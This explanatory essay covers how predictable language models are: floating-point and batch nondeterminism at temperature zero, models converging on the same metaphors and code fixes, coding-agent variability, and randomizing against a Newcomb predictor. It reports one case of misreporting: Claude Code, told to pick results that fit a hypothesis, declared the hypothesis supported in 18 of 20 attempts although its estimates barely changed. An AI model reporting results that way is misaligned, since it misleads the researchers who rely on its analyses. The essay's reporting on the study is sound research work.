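Counting works when a symmetry connects the solutions. If the starting weights and the training treat all five colors of Hanabi alike, a convention based on blue is exactly as likely as the same convention based on red. But you can't use symmetry to predict whether agents will base their conventions on colors or on numbers. You could estimate that by repeating the training and counting how often each kind appears, but you would need many runs. If none of ten runs produces some behavior, the chance that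 the next run will could still be as high as about 26%, at the 95% confidence level.

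## How rounding decides between near-tied words in language models

Running a language model is just a long calculation, so someone with a copy of its weights and the user's question can try to predict its answer by running the copy. The copy often gives a different answer, because computers round numbers and language models often come close to a tie between two words, which a small difference in rounding can decide.

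### Always taking the top word

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, it calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary. If two tokens score z₁ and z₂, the first is e^(z₁ − z₂) times as likely as the second. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

A setting called *temperature* controls how randomly the software picks each token. At temperature 1, it draws each token with the probability the model gives it. At temperature 0, it always takes the highest-scoring token, so the same question should get the same answer every time.

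Anthropic warns programmers in *Method*, a page of its documentation, that results at temperature zero "will not be fully deterministic". Some newer models don't let users set the temperature. According to OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, Claude Sonnet 5 ignores any temperature a user asks for.

### Adding the same numbers in a different order

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round off the rest. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000. Adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and adding 1,000 gives 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

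Language models often run in *bfloat16*, a 16-bit number format in which the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 1.0078, but adding 1 to either of them first gives exactly 1.

A model scores each token by adding up many products in layer after layer, rounding along the way, so a different order of addition can give slightly different scores. If two tokens are nearly tied, that can change which one scores highest.

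### Why the order changes

Many people blame parallel execution for rounding that differs from run to run. A graphics chip has many cores working at once, and the rounding would vary if it combined their results in whatever order they finished. Yuan and colleagues give this explanation, and similar timing effects do occur in chess engines that use several threads.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) shows that when a language model generates text, its calculations normally include no step that depends on which processor core finishes first. Multiplying the same two large grids of numbers 1,000 times on a graphics chip gave exactly the same result each time. If exactly the same set of requests reached a server together again, it would give the same answers.

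But a server processes many users' requests together in a *batch*, and the size of the batch varies. With a large batch, each core has enough work doing whole sums by itself. With a small batch, some cores would be idle, so the software may split each sum between several cores and then combine the parts, which changes the order of addition. Your answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server, which you can't see or control.

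Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran each text through a model twice alone and then in a batch. The top token was always the same in the two solo runs, but it sometimes differed in the batch run.

### A thousand answers about Richard Feynman

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

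All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, until they gave Feynman's birthplace. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". That first split leaves a predictor with less than 0.07 bits of uncertainty. Later splits added much more, bringing the uncertainty about the whole answer to between 3.7 and 6.3 bits.

The researchers then changed the software to add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, a property they call *batch invariance*. After this change, all 1,000 answers were identical.

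### What one different word can do

Once two answers differ by one token, the model is continuing two different texts, so its scores for the next token may differ by far more than a rounding error.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two attempts by a model to fix the same piece of software at temperature zero. The model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens, then one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run looked in a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the second looked through a whole directory and solved the task. The runs split before the model had used any tools, so the tools can't have caused the difference.

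Pairs of this model's runs typically split early, half of them by about token 32. But its success rate over 500 tasks stayed between 14.4% and 18.0% in ten rounds of testing. A predictor could therefore forecast its overall score fairly well without knowing what it would do on a given task.

Long answers seem to diverge more often because they contain more near-ties, not because the calculation gradually becomes less accurate. Yuan and colleagues suggest that rounding errors do build up as an answer gets longer, but Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026) found a different pattern in *MarginGate* when they compared a model's stored internal values in a batch with those from a fixed reference calculation. In five models, the difference stayed roughly level until the first token that didn't match, then jumped by a factor of at least 12.

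### Effects on accuracy and length

Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature zero on 12 setups, combining two types of graphics chip, two numbers of chips and three batch sizes. Two of the models were *reasoning models*, which write out long workings before they answer. The table shows how much the results varied between setups on 30 problems from a mathematics competition:

| Model | Standard deviation of accuracy (percentage points) | Average standard deviation of answer length (tokens) |
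|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.2 | 9,190 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.6 | 9,349 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.7 | 211 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.9 | 119 |

The 9-point figure looks large because the test had only 30 problems, so each one is worth 3.3 points. On a set of 500 problems, the same model's accuracy had a standard deviation of only about one point. Yet more than 90% of its answers to those problems differed in at least one place from one setup to another. With 32-bit numbers, which are much more precise, only 2.2% did.

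In one case, the two most likely tokens were "know" at 49.75% and "have" at 43.91%. On another setup, "have" was slightly more likely than "know", at 46.65% to 46.64%.

### How close the scores have to be

A margin of 0.05 between the top two tokens' scores makes the top token about 5% more likely than the runner-up, for example, 50% versus 47.6%.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty measured margins in a small Qwen model using *float16*, a 16-bit format eight times finer than bfloat16. They compared its top token when it ran alone and in a batch of 32, at 32,640 steps:

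| Margin | Steps | Reversals |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | 1,405 | 62 |
| 0.05 to below 0.1 | 1,158 | 0 |
| 0.1 to below 0.5 | 7,821 | 0 |
| 0.5 or more | 22,256 | 0 |

All 62 reversals came from the 4.3% of steps with the smallest margins, but the top token stayed the same in more than 95% of those steps. A small margin alone is therefore not enough to predict a reversal.

The 0.05 cutoff applies only to this model and number format. In a test on a different chip, switching from float16 to bfloat16 made the changes in margin eight times larger and raised the number of reversals from 45 to 320. With 32-bit numbers there were no reversals. In a later bfloat16 test, reversals occurred at margins of up to 0.5.

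Other models show a similar pattern. Chu and colleagues found that batching changed the top token in 0.3% to 1.3% of steps. In four of their five models, the two competing tokens were always among the top three. In the fifth, a reasoning model, about 10% of the alternatives were outside the top 50.

Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, looked at probabilities instead of the chosen tokens. Rounding changes the scores by similar amounts whether a token is likely or unlikely, but it matters most for probabilities in the middle. If only two tokens are in the running and the first has probability p, a small change δ in the difference between their scores changes p by about

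p(1 − p)δ

With δ = 0.1, a probability of 50% rises to 52.5%, but one of 99% rises only to 99.1%. Fu and colleagues found noticeable variation mainly in probabilities between 10% and 90%, with similar results across several models and four kinds of chip. They suggest using the probabilities from a single run to estimate how much repeated runs would differ. At temperature zero you would also need the probability of the second most likely token, since a token at 60% is fairly safe from being overtaken if the next one is at 30%.

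Very close to a tie, the winning token can change erratically. Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026) found in *Numerical Instability and Chaos* that a tiny change to a model's input either rounds away completely or grows as it passes through the layers. They adjusted the numbers representing "The capital of France is" until two next tokens were almost tied, then varied those numbers in steps of 0.0000000001. The inputs formed about 800 separate patches, where a smooth boundary would have left one region for each token. A predictor therefore can't tell which token wins just by checking which side of a line the input is on.

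### Training for wider margins

If small margins cause reversals, training a model to have fewer of them should help. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty added a penalty to the usual training objective:

max(0, m − (z₁ − z₂))

where z₁ and z₂ are the two highest scores and m is the margin they want. The penalty is zero if the margin is already at least m. They set m to twice the 99.9th percentile of the changes that batching made to the margin.

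They applied the penalty while training a small Qwen model on school mathematics problems. 38.1% of its answers differed between running alone and running in a batch, compared with 53.8% for a model trained on the same problems without the penalty. Accuracy was also lower with the penalty, at 33.06% compared with 35.94%.

The penalty favors whichever token is already ahead, whether or not it is correct. The researchers first tried widening the gap between the correct token and its closest rival, but this created new near-ties. For example, if the correct token was in seventh place, training pushed it up until it was close to the leader.

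The remaining reversals happened at about the same margins as before, since training doesn't change how the chip rounds. The benefit didn't carry over to programming problems. The researchers trained only small models this way, so it isn't clear how well the method would work on large ones.

### The cost of always adding in the same order

Batch invariance removes this source of variation without changing the model, but it slows the server down. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for its two faster versions. With batch invariance, tests that had produced up to 18 different answers in 50 attempts each produced only one.

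Chu and colleagues save time by rechecking only the steps with small margins. Their software recalculates those steps in a fixed way and replaces the token if the result differs. For one Llama model, it had to recheck 18.6% of steps to make every answer repeatable. For the reasoning model it had to recheck 49.5%, because near-ties were more common.

A predictor may also need the same kind of chip. *EigenAI* (2026) reports that every score and token matched exactly in 10,000 runs on two machines with identical chips and software. On a different type of chip, the scores differed by about one part in ten million.

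### What an exact copy can predict

Suppose a predictor has an exact copy of a model and the same type of chip, but doesn't know how busy the server will be, which affects how requests are batched. The copy predicts short answers more reliably than long ones. Chu and colleagues found that batching changed the top token at 0.48% of steps for one Llama model. If the risk is the same at every step, the copy has a 62% chance of getting 100 tokens exactly right, a 9% chance for 500 tokens, and a less than 1% chance for 1,000.

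The predictor does much better if it can see the real text as it appears. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for checking whether a company is running the model it advertises. The checker runs its own copy of the model on the text so far and predicts each next token. More than 98% of its predictions were correct, and where they weren't, there were usually only two or three plausible tokens. An early mistake doesn't affect later predictions, because the checker continues from the real text.

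This worked even at temperature 1, because the checker knew the random seed. The software adds a random number to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total, so someone who knows the random numbers is again uncertain only about near-ties.

A predictor that doesn't see the real text can use its copy of the model to find the near-ties and continue the text from each option. At the rates in the float16 test, a 1,000-token answer would contain about 43 near-ties and two reversals. Continuing from both options at every near-tie would produce trillions of texts, but most would be very unlikely.

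Knowing the server's load would help, and a rough idea of it might be enough. In one test by Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, batches of 16, 32 and 64 gave exactly the same statistics, apparently because the software added numbers in the same order for all three. But with texts of 384 tokens, batches of 8 and 16 changed the margin at more than half of the steps, while a batch of 32 changed none. With 512 tokens, no batch size they tried made any difference. A predictor that tested its copy only at that length could wrongly conclude that the load doesn't matter.

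The predictor may not need the exact words. Queens is part of New York City, so both versions of the Feynman answer put his birth in the same city. If the predictor needs only a one-word answer and one answer leads by a wide margin, it can be almost certain which the model will give. If "yes" and "no" are nearly tied, the predictor can see that from the copy, but the answer may depend on how many other people are using the server.

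## What language models do when many answers would be acceptable

Someone who asks a chatbot for a metaphor about time would accept thousands of different answers. Yet you can guess that the answer will compare time to a river and usually be right, even for a model you have never used, and even though chatbots usually draw each word partly at random. If a model instead chose evenly among 1,000 metaphors, you would face about ten bits of uncertainty.

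### Time is a river

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 26,000 open-ended requests that people had made to a chatbot. They gave 100 of these to more than 70 models and sampled 50 answers per request from each model. They sampled at temperature 1, excluding only the least likely words at each step.

To compare two answers, a program turned each into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The similarity between two lists is close to 1 if the answers mean nearly the same thing and close to 0 if they are unrelated. In 79% of cases, a model's 50 answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were almost as alike, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked to describe a range of phone cases, models from two different companies both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our".

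In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated part of the study with 15 mostly newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The average similarity between answers from the same model was again about 0.8. Of 750 answers to "Write a metaphor about time", 604 compared time to a river. Among the 617 answers that gave only one metaphor, 85% used the river. A predictor would therefore have about 0.9 bits of uncertainty about which comparison an answer makes, but far more about its exact wording.

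Schaeffer and colleagues nevertheless dispute what the similarity scores mean. Jiang and colleagues used answers to unrelated requests, which score only 0.1 to 0.2, as a reference point. But two answers to the same request share a topic and usually a style, even when they express different ideas. Such pairs, like a river metaphor and a thief metaphor, typically score 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them score above 0.8.

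This objection seems right, so counts of ideas are more useful to a predictor than similarity scores. The counts also show that answers about time are unusually easy to predict. Across twelve topics, including hope, travel and the internet, the most common idea accounted for 48% of the answers that had a clear central idea.

People might say "river" as often as language models do, since the metaphor is ancient. Schaeffer and colleagues paid people online for answers to check this, but suspected that language models wrote most of them. A predictor can use the pattern whether or not people share it.

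### Two or three answers out of ten

Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025), in *NoveltyBench*, used 1,100 requests such as "Tell me a riddle" and "List a capital city in Africa". They drew ten answers per request from 20 models at temperature 1. They counted two answers as different only if someone who had seen one would benefit from seeing the other. A program trained on human judgments did the counting, and it agreed with people 79% of the time. A second score, out of 10, also took into account how good the answers were:

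| Model | Different answers out of ten | Usefulness of the set |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| GPT-4o | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion weights | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion weights | 5.7 | 4.6 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion weights | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | 6.7 | 2.8 |

Larger models in the same family often gave less varied answers. Much of the smallest Llama model's extra variety must have come from poor answers, since its usefulness score is low. But the small Gemma model had the highest usefulness score, so poor answers can't explain the extra variety in every case.

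Eight of the researchers also answered 100 of the requests. Their answers were more varied than those of most of the leading models, although all eight worked or studied at the same university.

A request for a random number gives a model no reason to prefer any answer. If the model chose evenly among the whole numbers from −10 to 10, its answer would have 4.4 bits of uncertainty. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found that most models instead gave 3, −3, 7 and −7 far more often than an even choice would produce. Most models did choose almost evenly when asked for a random four-digit PIN.

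The bias also depends on the language of the request. Some models chose almost evenly among the answers in one language and gave the same few answers in another. *Deterministic or probabilistic?* (2025) found the least bias in Japanese. A predictor who has tested a model only in English could therefore be wrong about its answers in another language. The paper also found that large models were at least as predictable as small ones.

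### Which stage of training narrows the answers?

Developers usually build a chatbot in stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict text, much of it from the web. In *instruction tuning*, it learns from examples of requests and good answers. *Preference training* then makes the model more likely to give answers that people, or a program that imitates their judgments, rate highly.

Many researchers blamed the narrowing on the later stages. Robert Kirk and colleagues reported in 2024, for example, that models gave less varied answers after preference training than after instruction tuning alone. The usual mathematical description of preference training shows how this can happen. If an answer y has probability P₀(y) beforehand and a rating of r(y), the ideal result of the training is a probability proportional to

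P₀(y) e^(r(y)/β)

where β controls how strongly the training holds the model to its earlier behavior. Suppose "river" was three times as likely as "thief" beforehand. If raters score it 0.1 higher and β is 0.05, it becomes about 22 times as likely. But if raters like both equally, it stays three times as likely. So preference training can turn a slight preference into a strong habit, but when ratings tie, the earlier stages decide.

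*Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) measured the narrowing after each stage of training in four openly available models. Most of the narrowing had happened by the end of instruction tuning, when the average similarity was above 0.7 for most requests. Preference training and a final stage that rewards correct answers raised the similarity only slightly. Largely the same requests got the most uniform answers after each stage.

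They then tested whether instruction tuning creates these habits or only reveals them. They fine-tuned a pretrained Llama model on about 1,000 examples, adding one example with a new metaphor for each of five topics. After an example that began "Time is a sandwich", the model still compared time to a river in 48% of its answers and didn't adopt the sandwich metaphor. It took five to seven copies of an example for the model to adopt an implausible metaphor like this. By contrast, one example of the metaphor the model already used most for a topic raised that metaphor's share of answers to between 48% and 92%.

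The habits also appeared in models that had been through pretraining only. When the researchers gave such a model the start of a metaphor about time to complete, its answers varied widely, and one compared time to a rubber band. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." in front, as a chatbot might, each model strongly favored one comparison:

| Topic | Llama 3.1 | OLMo 3 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | River, 87% | Thief, 85% | Thief, 76% |
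| Doubt | Shadow, 51% | Shadow, 30% | Shadow, 37% |
| Language | Bridge, 21% | Bridge, 56% | Bridge, 43% |
| Hope | Light, 33% | Candle, 29% | Lighthouse, 34% |
| Nostalgia | Time machine, 30% | Blanket, 31% | Ghost, 16% |

This is good evidence that many of the models' most common answers come from pretraining, at least for metaphors. But the training experiments used one small model and few examples, and companies use far more data for instruction tuning.

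### Guessing one model from another

If you guessed that two of these three models had the same favorite for a topic, you would be right in 7 of the 15 possible comparisons. Even for hope, where all three favorites differ, each involves light. For nostalgia, knowing one model's favorite would help you much less in predicting another's.

*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) attributes such agreement to what the models have in common. Their developers draw on overlapping collections of web pages, use similar network designs, train the networks to predict the next word, and then train them further in similar ways. These similarities act as a shared tie-breaking rule. Nothing in the request makes a river a better choice than a thief, but two models that learned from much the same text may favor the same one.

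Nobody has isolated the cause. Jiang and colleagues suggest that some models may also have learned from text that other models wrote. Fortier and colleagues found in a preliminary analysis that a metaphor's frequency in the training text isn't enough to predict whether a model will favor it. A direct test would be to train similar models on non-overlapping collections of text.

Wrong answers provide further evidence. Two models may agree on a correct answer just because they both know it, but that can't explain why they make the same mistake. If a question has three wrong options and two models pick among them evenly and independently, they will agree a third of the time when both are wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors were correlated, more strongly for accurate models and for those with the same developer or underlying design. Some of this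 correlation may come from the questions, because one wrong option can be more tempting than the rest.

Models also give similar answers in more demanding work. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) had 12 models propose research hypotheses. Hypotheses from different models were nearly as similar as those from repeated attempts by one model, so asking several models may add less variety than you'd expect.

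### Programs that pass the same tests

Software problems often have many correct solutions. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects. A model gets a description of the problem and the project's code, and hidden tests check its fix.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of these problems, which its o3 model had not solved reliably in 64 attempts. Engineers found serious flaws in the tests or the description for 59.4% of them. In 49 problems (35.5%), the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One test, for example, loads a function called `get_annotation`, a name the description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses a different name fails.

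The people who wrote such tests had one solution in mind, and correct solutions often differed from it. The audited problems were unusually hard for the model, so the share across all 500 is probably lower. But OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later estimated that about 30% of the tasks in a newer set, SWE-Bench Pro, were also broken. Overly strict tests were again one of the main faults.

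Models sometimes passed these tests by recalling the published solution. One problem required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't ask for. While working on it, GPT-5.2 recalled that the project had added this parameter in a later version. Training data can therefore determine which of several equally good programs a model writes, just as it can determine which metaphor a model uses.

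Peng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Correct Fixes Run Alike*, compared correct fixes by four recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, on 339 problems from SWE-bench Verified and a newer, harder set. They ignored comments and formatting. When two models both solved a SWE-bench problem, they wrote identical code in 29% to 36% of cases, depending on the pair. On the harder set, the range was 16% to 37%. Counting the human developers' fixes, 77% of the problems had at least two different correct solutions, and 11% had five.

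Agreement is much higher on where the models made their changes. *Coherence Collapse* (2026) examined 350 SWE-bench problems that at least two models had solved. In 93.7% of them, all the successful models edited exactly the same functions. Both results can be true because small differences compound, as in the eight-step plan. Two models that agree on each of ten small choices 90% of the time will write identical fixes only about 35% of the time.

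Different code can also follow the same approach. In one case, Peng and colleagues found five different fixes that used only two strategies. GPT, Claude and the human developers used one strategy, while DeepSeek and Qwen used the other.

Models seem to use fewer approaches than people. Jangra and Muresan (2026), in *DivAlgo*, had 24 models write 50 programs each for 1,000 competition problems. Their variety score ranges from 1, if all the programs are alike, to the number of programs, if they have nothing in common. Human solutions scored 14.3, while the most varied model scored 4.8. Combining programs from all 24 models raised the score only to 6.7. The models also tended to use whichever approach was more popular among people, so a predictor could make a reasonable guess from human solutions alone.

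Models fail on partly different problems. *A Single Patch Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that the best single system solved 396 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems, while a pool of systems solved 443 between them. So the other systems solved 47 of the 104 problems that the best one missed.

### Turning up the randomness

Raising the temperature has little effect when one answer is much more likely than the others. The software divides every token's score by the temperature before drawing a token. Suppose "river" and "thief" are the only two options, and "river" is nine times as likely at temperature 1. The model then picks "river" 90% of the time. At temperature 0.5 the odds become 81 to 1, and it picks "river" almost 99% of the time. At temperature 2 the odds fall to 3 to 1, and it still picks "river" 75% of the time.

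Raising the temperature had similarly modest effects in experiments. When Jiang and colleagues tried temperature 2 with a filter that removes unlikely words, 61% of pairs of answers still had a similarity above 0.8. In the programming study, raising the temperature from 0.2 to 0.8 added about 1 to the variety score, and raising it further to 1.2 added another 0.5. The weaker models also wrote fewer correct programs at higher temperatures.

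Changing the request can increase variety more. Jangra and Muresan repeatedly asked a model for a solution different from its previous ones. In the best case, its programs scored 70.5% as high for variety as the same number of human programs. Asking for a specific approach that a model didn't normally use helped less, raising the share of its programs that used it from 15% to only 35%.

When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, the share of answers with the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%, again excluding answers without a clear central idea. However, *On the Diversity of Analogy Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found limited variety in models' analogies even when the prompt asked for it. A predictor who knows the model but not the wording of the request can therefore be overconfident, though perhaps not by much.

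### Forty analyses of the same data

An agent that works for an hour makes far more choices than a chatbot writing one metaphor, so its exact steps are harder to predict. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) repeated each coding task ten times with the same instructions. On a typical task, the agent read about 2.5 times as much text in the attempt where it read the most as in the one where it read the least. Setting the temperature to zero doesn't remove such differences. Bjarnason and colleagues found that it only makes runs diverge later.

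An agent's general habits are steadier. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026) analyzed 143,209 records of agents at work. Agents with nearly the same results worked in consistently different ways, and the differences held across projects and programming languages. So if you have watched an agent on one project, you can predict something about how it will work on the next.

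In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code and Codex survey data from several countries and asked them whether immigration reduces public support for social policies, a question with no agreed method of analysis. Each agent did the whole analysis 20 times, with no memory of earlier attempts. Human research teams had already analyzed the same data.

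Each attempt involved fitting statistical models, which differ in choices such as which countries to include. The overlap in the table is the number of choices that two statistical models share, divided by the number that appear in either:

| | Claude Code | Codex | Human teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical models per attempt | 14–107 | 2–58 | 1–54 |
| Typical overlap within the group | About 0.45 | 0.70 | About 0.45 |
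| Attempts that supported the hypothesis | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 8 of 72 |

The first two rows for people cover a random sample of 20 teams. The typical overlap between a Claude Code model and a Codex model was 0.55, higher than between two Claude Code models. So even a predictor who had read one of Claude Code's analyses would have had little chance of predicting every choice in the next. But the predictor could have been 85% to 90% sure that either agent would find no support for the hypothesis.

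That forecast depended on neutral instructions. When the researchers told the agents to select the results that best fitted the hypothesis, Claude Code declared the hypothesis supported in 18 of 20 attempts, although its estimates hardly changed. Codex did so in only five of 20, so a prediction based on Claude Code's response to this instruction would have been very inaccurate for Codex.

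## Predicting an agent that randomizes in Newcomb's problem

Chatbots and coding agents vary from one attempt to the next without trying to be unpredictable, but an agent in Newcomb's problem may have a reason to try. If it flips a coin to decide whether to take only the closed box or both boxes, even a predictor that knows everything about the agent can't know what it will do.

Nozick prevents agents from gaining by randomizing in the first endnote of the 1969 paper that introduced the problem. If the predictor expects you to randomize consciously, such as by flipping a coin or going by the color of the next thing you see, it leaves the closed box empty. Without some such rule, using a coin can earn you slightly more than one-boxing does and make the predictor much less accurate.

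### What a coin is worth

Suppose you use a randomizing device whose output the predictor can't foresee, and you one-box with probability p and take both boxes otherwise. Even a predictor that knows p exactly is right with probability p if it predicts one-boxing and 1 − p if it predicts two-boxing. Its best possible accuracy is therefore max(p, 1 − p), which is 75% at p = 0.75 and no better than guessing at p = 0.5.

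Let f(p) be the probability that the predictor fills the closed box for someone with your p. You always get what is in that box, and you get another $1,000 whenever the device tells you to take both, so you expect

f(p) × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000

If the predictor always fills the box for a sure one-boxer, a mix beats one-boxing only when

1 − f(p) < (1 − p)/1,000

In other words, your chance of finding the box empty has to be less than a thousandth of your chance of taking both.

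If the predictor simply tries to be right as often as possible, it fills the box whenever p, the probability that you take only one box, is above one half. Your expected winnings are then $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000. The online essay *Cheating Omega* gives the example of flipping two quantum coins and taking both boxes only if both land tails, so p is 0.75 and the expected winnings are $1,000,250. As p falls toward one half, the expected winnings approach $1,000,500.

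When p is exactly one half, both predictions are equally accurate, so the predictor has to break a tie. If it fills the box, you expect $1,000,500. If it leaves the box empty, you expect $500, and no mix is best, because you can always gain a little more by moving p closer to one half without reaching it.

The coins also work against a less reliable predictor. If it reverses 1% of its predictions at random, one-boxing is worth $990,000, flipping the two coins $990,250 and two-boxing $11,000. If the predictor only guesses, two-boxing is worth $501,000, which is $500 more than a nearly even mix. The essay miscalculates the value of two-boxing as $500,500 and so concludes that the mix does as well. The nearly even mix is better than two-boxing only if the predictor reverses fewer than 49.975% of its predictions.

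### Other ways to fill the box

A predictor can discourage mixing by setting a higher threshold t and filling the box only if p is at least t. Your best mix is then p = t, which is worth $1,000,000 + (1 − t) × $1,000. Mixing gains you $100 with a threshold of 0.9, but only 50 cents with 0.9995.

The predictor could also fill the box with probability p, the same probability with which you one-box. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described a predictor like this in 2013, according to *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026). Your expected payoff is then p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000. Each percentage point of two-boxing costs you $9,990, so you do best to one-box every time. The same formula applies if the predictor foresees the coin's outcome and fills the box exactly when that outcome will lead you to one-box.

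Finally, it can punish all mixing, as Nozick's rule does. Any mix then earns only (1 − p) × $1,000, which is worse than two-boxing. The table compares the five predictors, counting an empty box as a prediction of two-boxing:

| The predictor fills the box | Accuracy at p = 0.75 | Winnings at p = 0.75 | Best p | Winnings at best p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If p is above 0.5 | 75% | $1,000,250 | Just above 0.5 | Almost $1,000,500 |
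| If p is at least 0.9 | 25% | $250 | 0.9 | $1,000,100 |
| With probability p | 62.5% | $750,250 | 1 | $1,000,000 |
| If the coin will say "one box" | 100% | $750,250 | 1 | $1,000,000 |
| Only if p is 1 | 25% | $250 | 1 | $1,000,000 |

The first predictor is as accurate as possible for any given p, but it encourages agents to choose a p that makes them hard to predict. The second is inaccurate for an agent that chooses p = 0.75. But an agent that knows the threshold and wants money will choose p = 0.9, so the predictor will be right 90% of the time.

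The predictor's rule also affects how precisely we can predict an agent that accepts slightly less than the best result. Suppose the agent tolerates an expected loss of up to $500, or about 0.05% of the best result. Against the first predictor, every p above one half is then near-optimal, so someone who knows only that the agent optimizes can't tell whether it will one-box with certainty or with a probability barely above one half. Against a predictor that fills the box with probability p, the same tolerance allows only values above about 0.9995.

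### Three simulations

Neal considers a predictor that runs three imperfect simulations of you and goes with the majority. Each simulated copy of you randomizes separately, so the predictor fills the box with probability

f(p) = 3p² − 2p³

The best p is about 0.99983, which earns eight cents more than always one-boxing. Randomizing gains a little because a small chance x of taking both boxes adds $1,000 × x on average, while the box is empty only if at least two simulations take both, which happens with a probability of about 3x².

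With one simulation, f(p) = p, and you gain nothing by mixing. With 101 simulations, the best p falls to about 0.70, and mixing is worth about $287 more than one-boxing. So a predictor that runs more simulations learns your p more precisely, but if it still predicts the majority choice, it gives you a reason to be less predictable. Its accuracy falls from 100% with one simulation to about 70% with 101.

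### Mixing after the predictor has acted

Evidential decision theory rates an option by how well you would expect to do if you learned that you had chosen it, while causal decision theory rates it by what it would cause. Both theories apply to a choice of p.

Let q be your probability that the box is full. If the predictor has already acted, nothing you do can change the contents, so under causal decision theory a mix is worth q × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000. For any q, this is highest at p = 0, which means always taking both boxes. With the contents fixed, the value of a mix is a weighted average of the values of the two acts, so it can't be higher than the value of the better act. A mix can be worth more than both acts only if choosing it affects whether the box is full.

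Evidential theory treats your p as evidence about the box, so it uses f(p) instead of q and recommends the best p in the table for each predictor. Causal theory agrees if you set p before the predictor examines you, because your choice then affects what the predictor does. It also agrees in the three-simulation case if you accept Neal's view that you couldn't tell whether you were the real participant or a simulated one, because your choice might then be one of the three that determine the prediction.

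An agent that learns by minimizing regret can do badly here if regret is the gap between its reward and the reward of the best act given the same box contents. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) discusses a version of the problem in which the value of one-boxing is proportional to the probability that the agent one-boxes. Two-boxing never causes regret because it takes all the available money. Minimizing regret therefore leads the agent to always two-box, which makes the closed box worthless and gives the agent the lowest reward.

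Keeping to a mix is also harder than choosing one. Suppose you settle on p = 0.8, and the device selects one box. If the predictor fills the box whenever p is above one half, you can infer that the box is full whatever the device selects, so even evidential theory seems to favor ignoring the device and taking both. But if you would always do that, your real p is zero, and a predictor that foresees this leaves the box empty. You collect the extra money only if you can bind yourself to follow the device. An evidential reasoner might follow it even without being bound, because disobeying would be evidence that the predictor had foreseen it and left the box empty.

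Neal shows that a predictor can have a good record by knowing each person's p, without knowing how that person will act. Suppose half of all participants one-box with probability 0.8 and half with probability 0.2, and the predictor can tell the two groups apart. It predicts one-boxing for the first group and two-boxing for the second, and it is right 80% of the time, both for people who take one box and for people who take both. Someone who knew only this record would think that one-boxing gives an 80% chance of the million. But someone who knows they are in the first group can be sure the million is there, and that taking both boxes would earn them $1,000 more.

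### Is this still Newcomb's problem?

Several commenters under *Cheating Omega* object that it changes the problem. Neal, by contrast, thinks that because people often randomize in games, banning it is about as odd as having the predictor leave the box empty for anyone who uses logarithms while deliberating.

The commenters and Neal both seem right, but about different questions. The coin is a distraction if the question is whether evidence or causation should guide a choice, and Nozick's rule removes it. Neal also sets randomizing aside for most of the discussion, because the usual arguments favor one act or the other, and anyone who ends up indifferent can pick either. But we can't assume that agents won't use coins if we want to know how well a real predictor could do.

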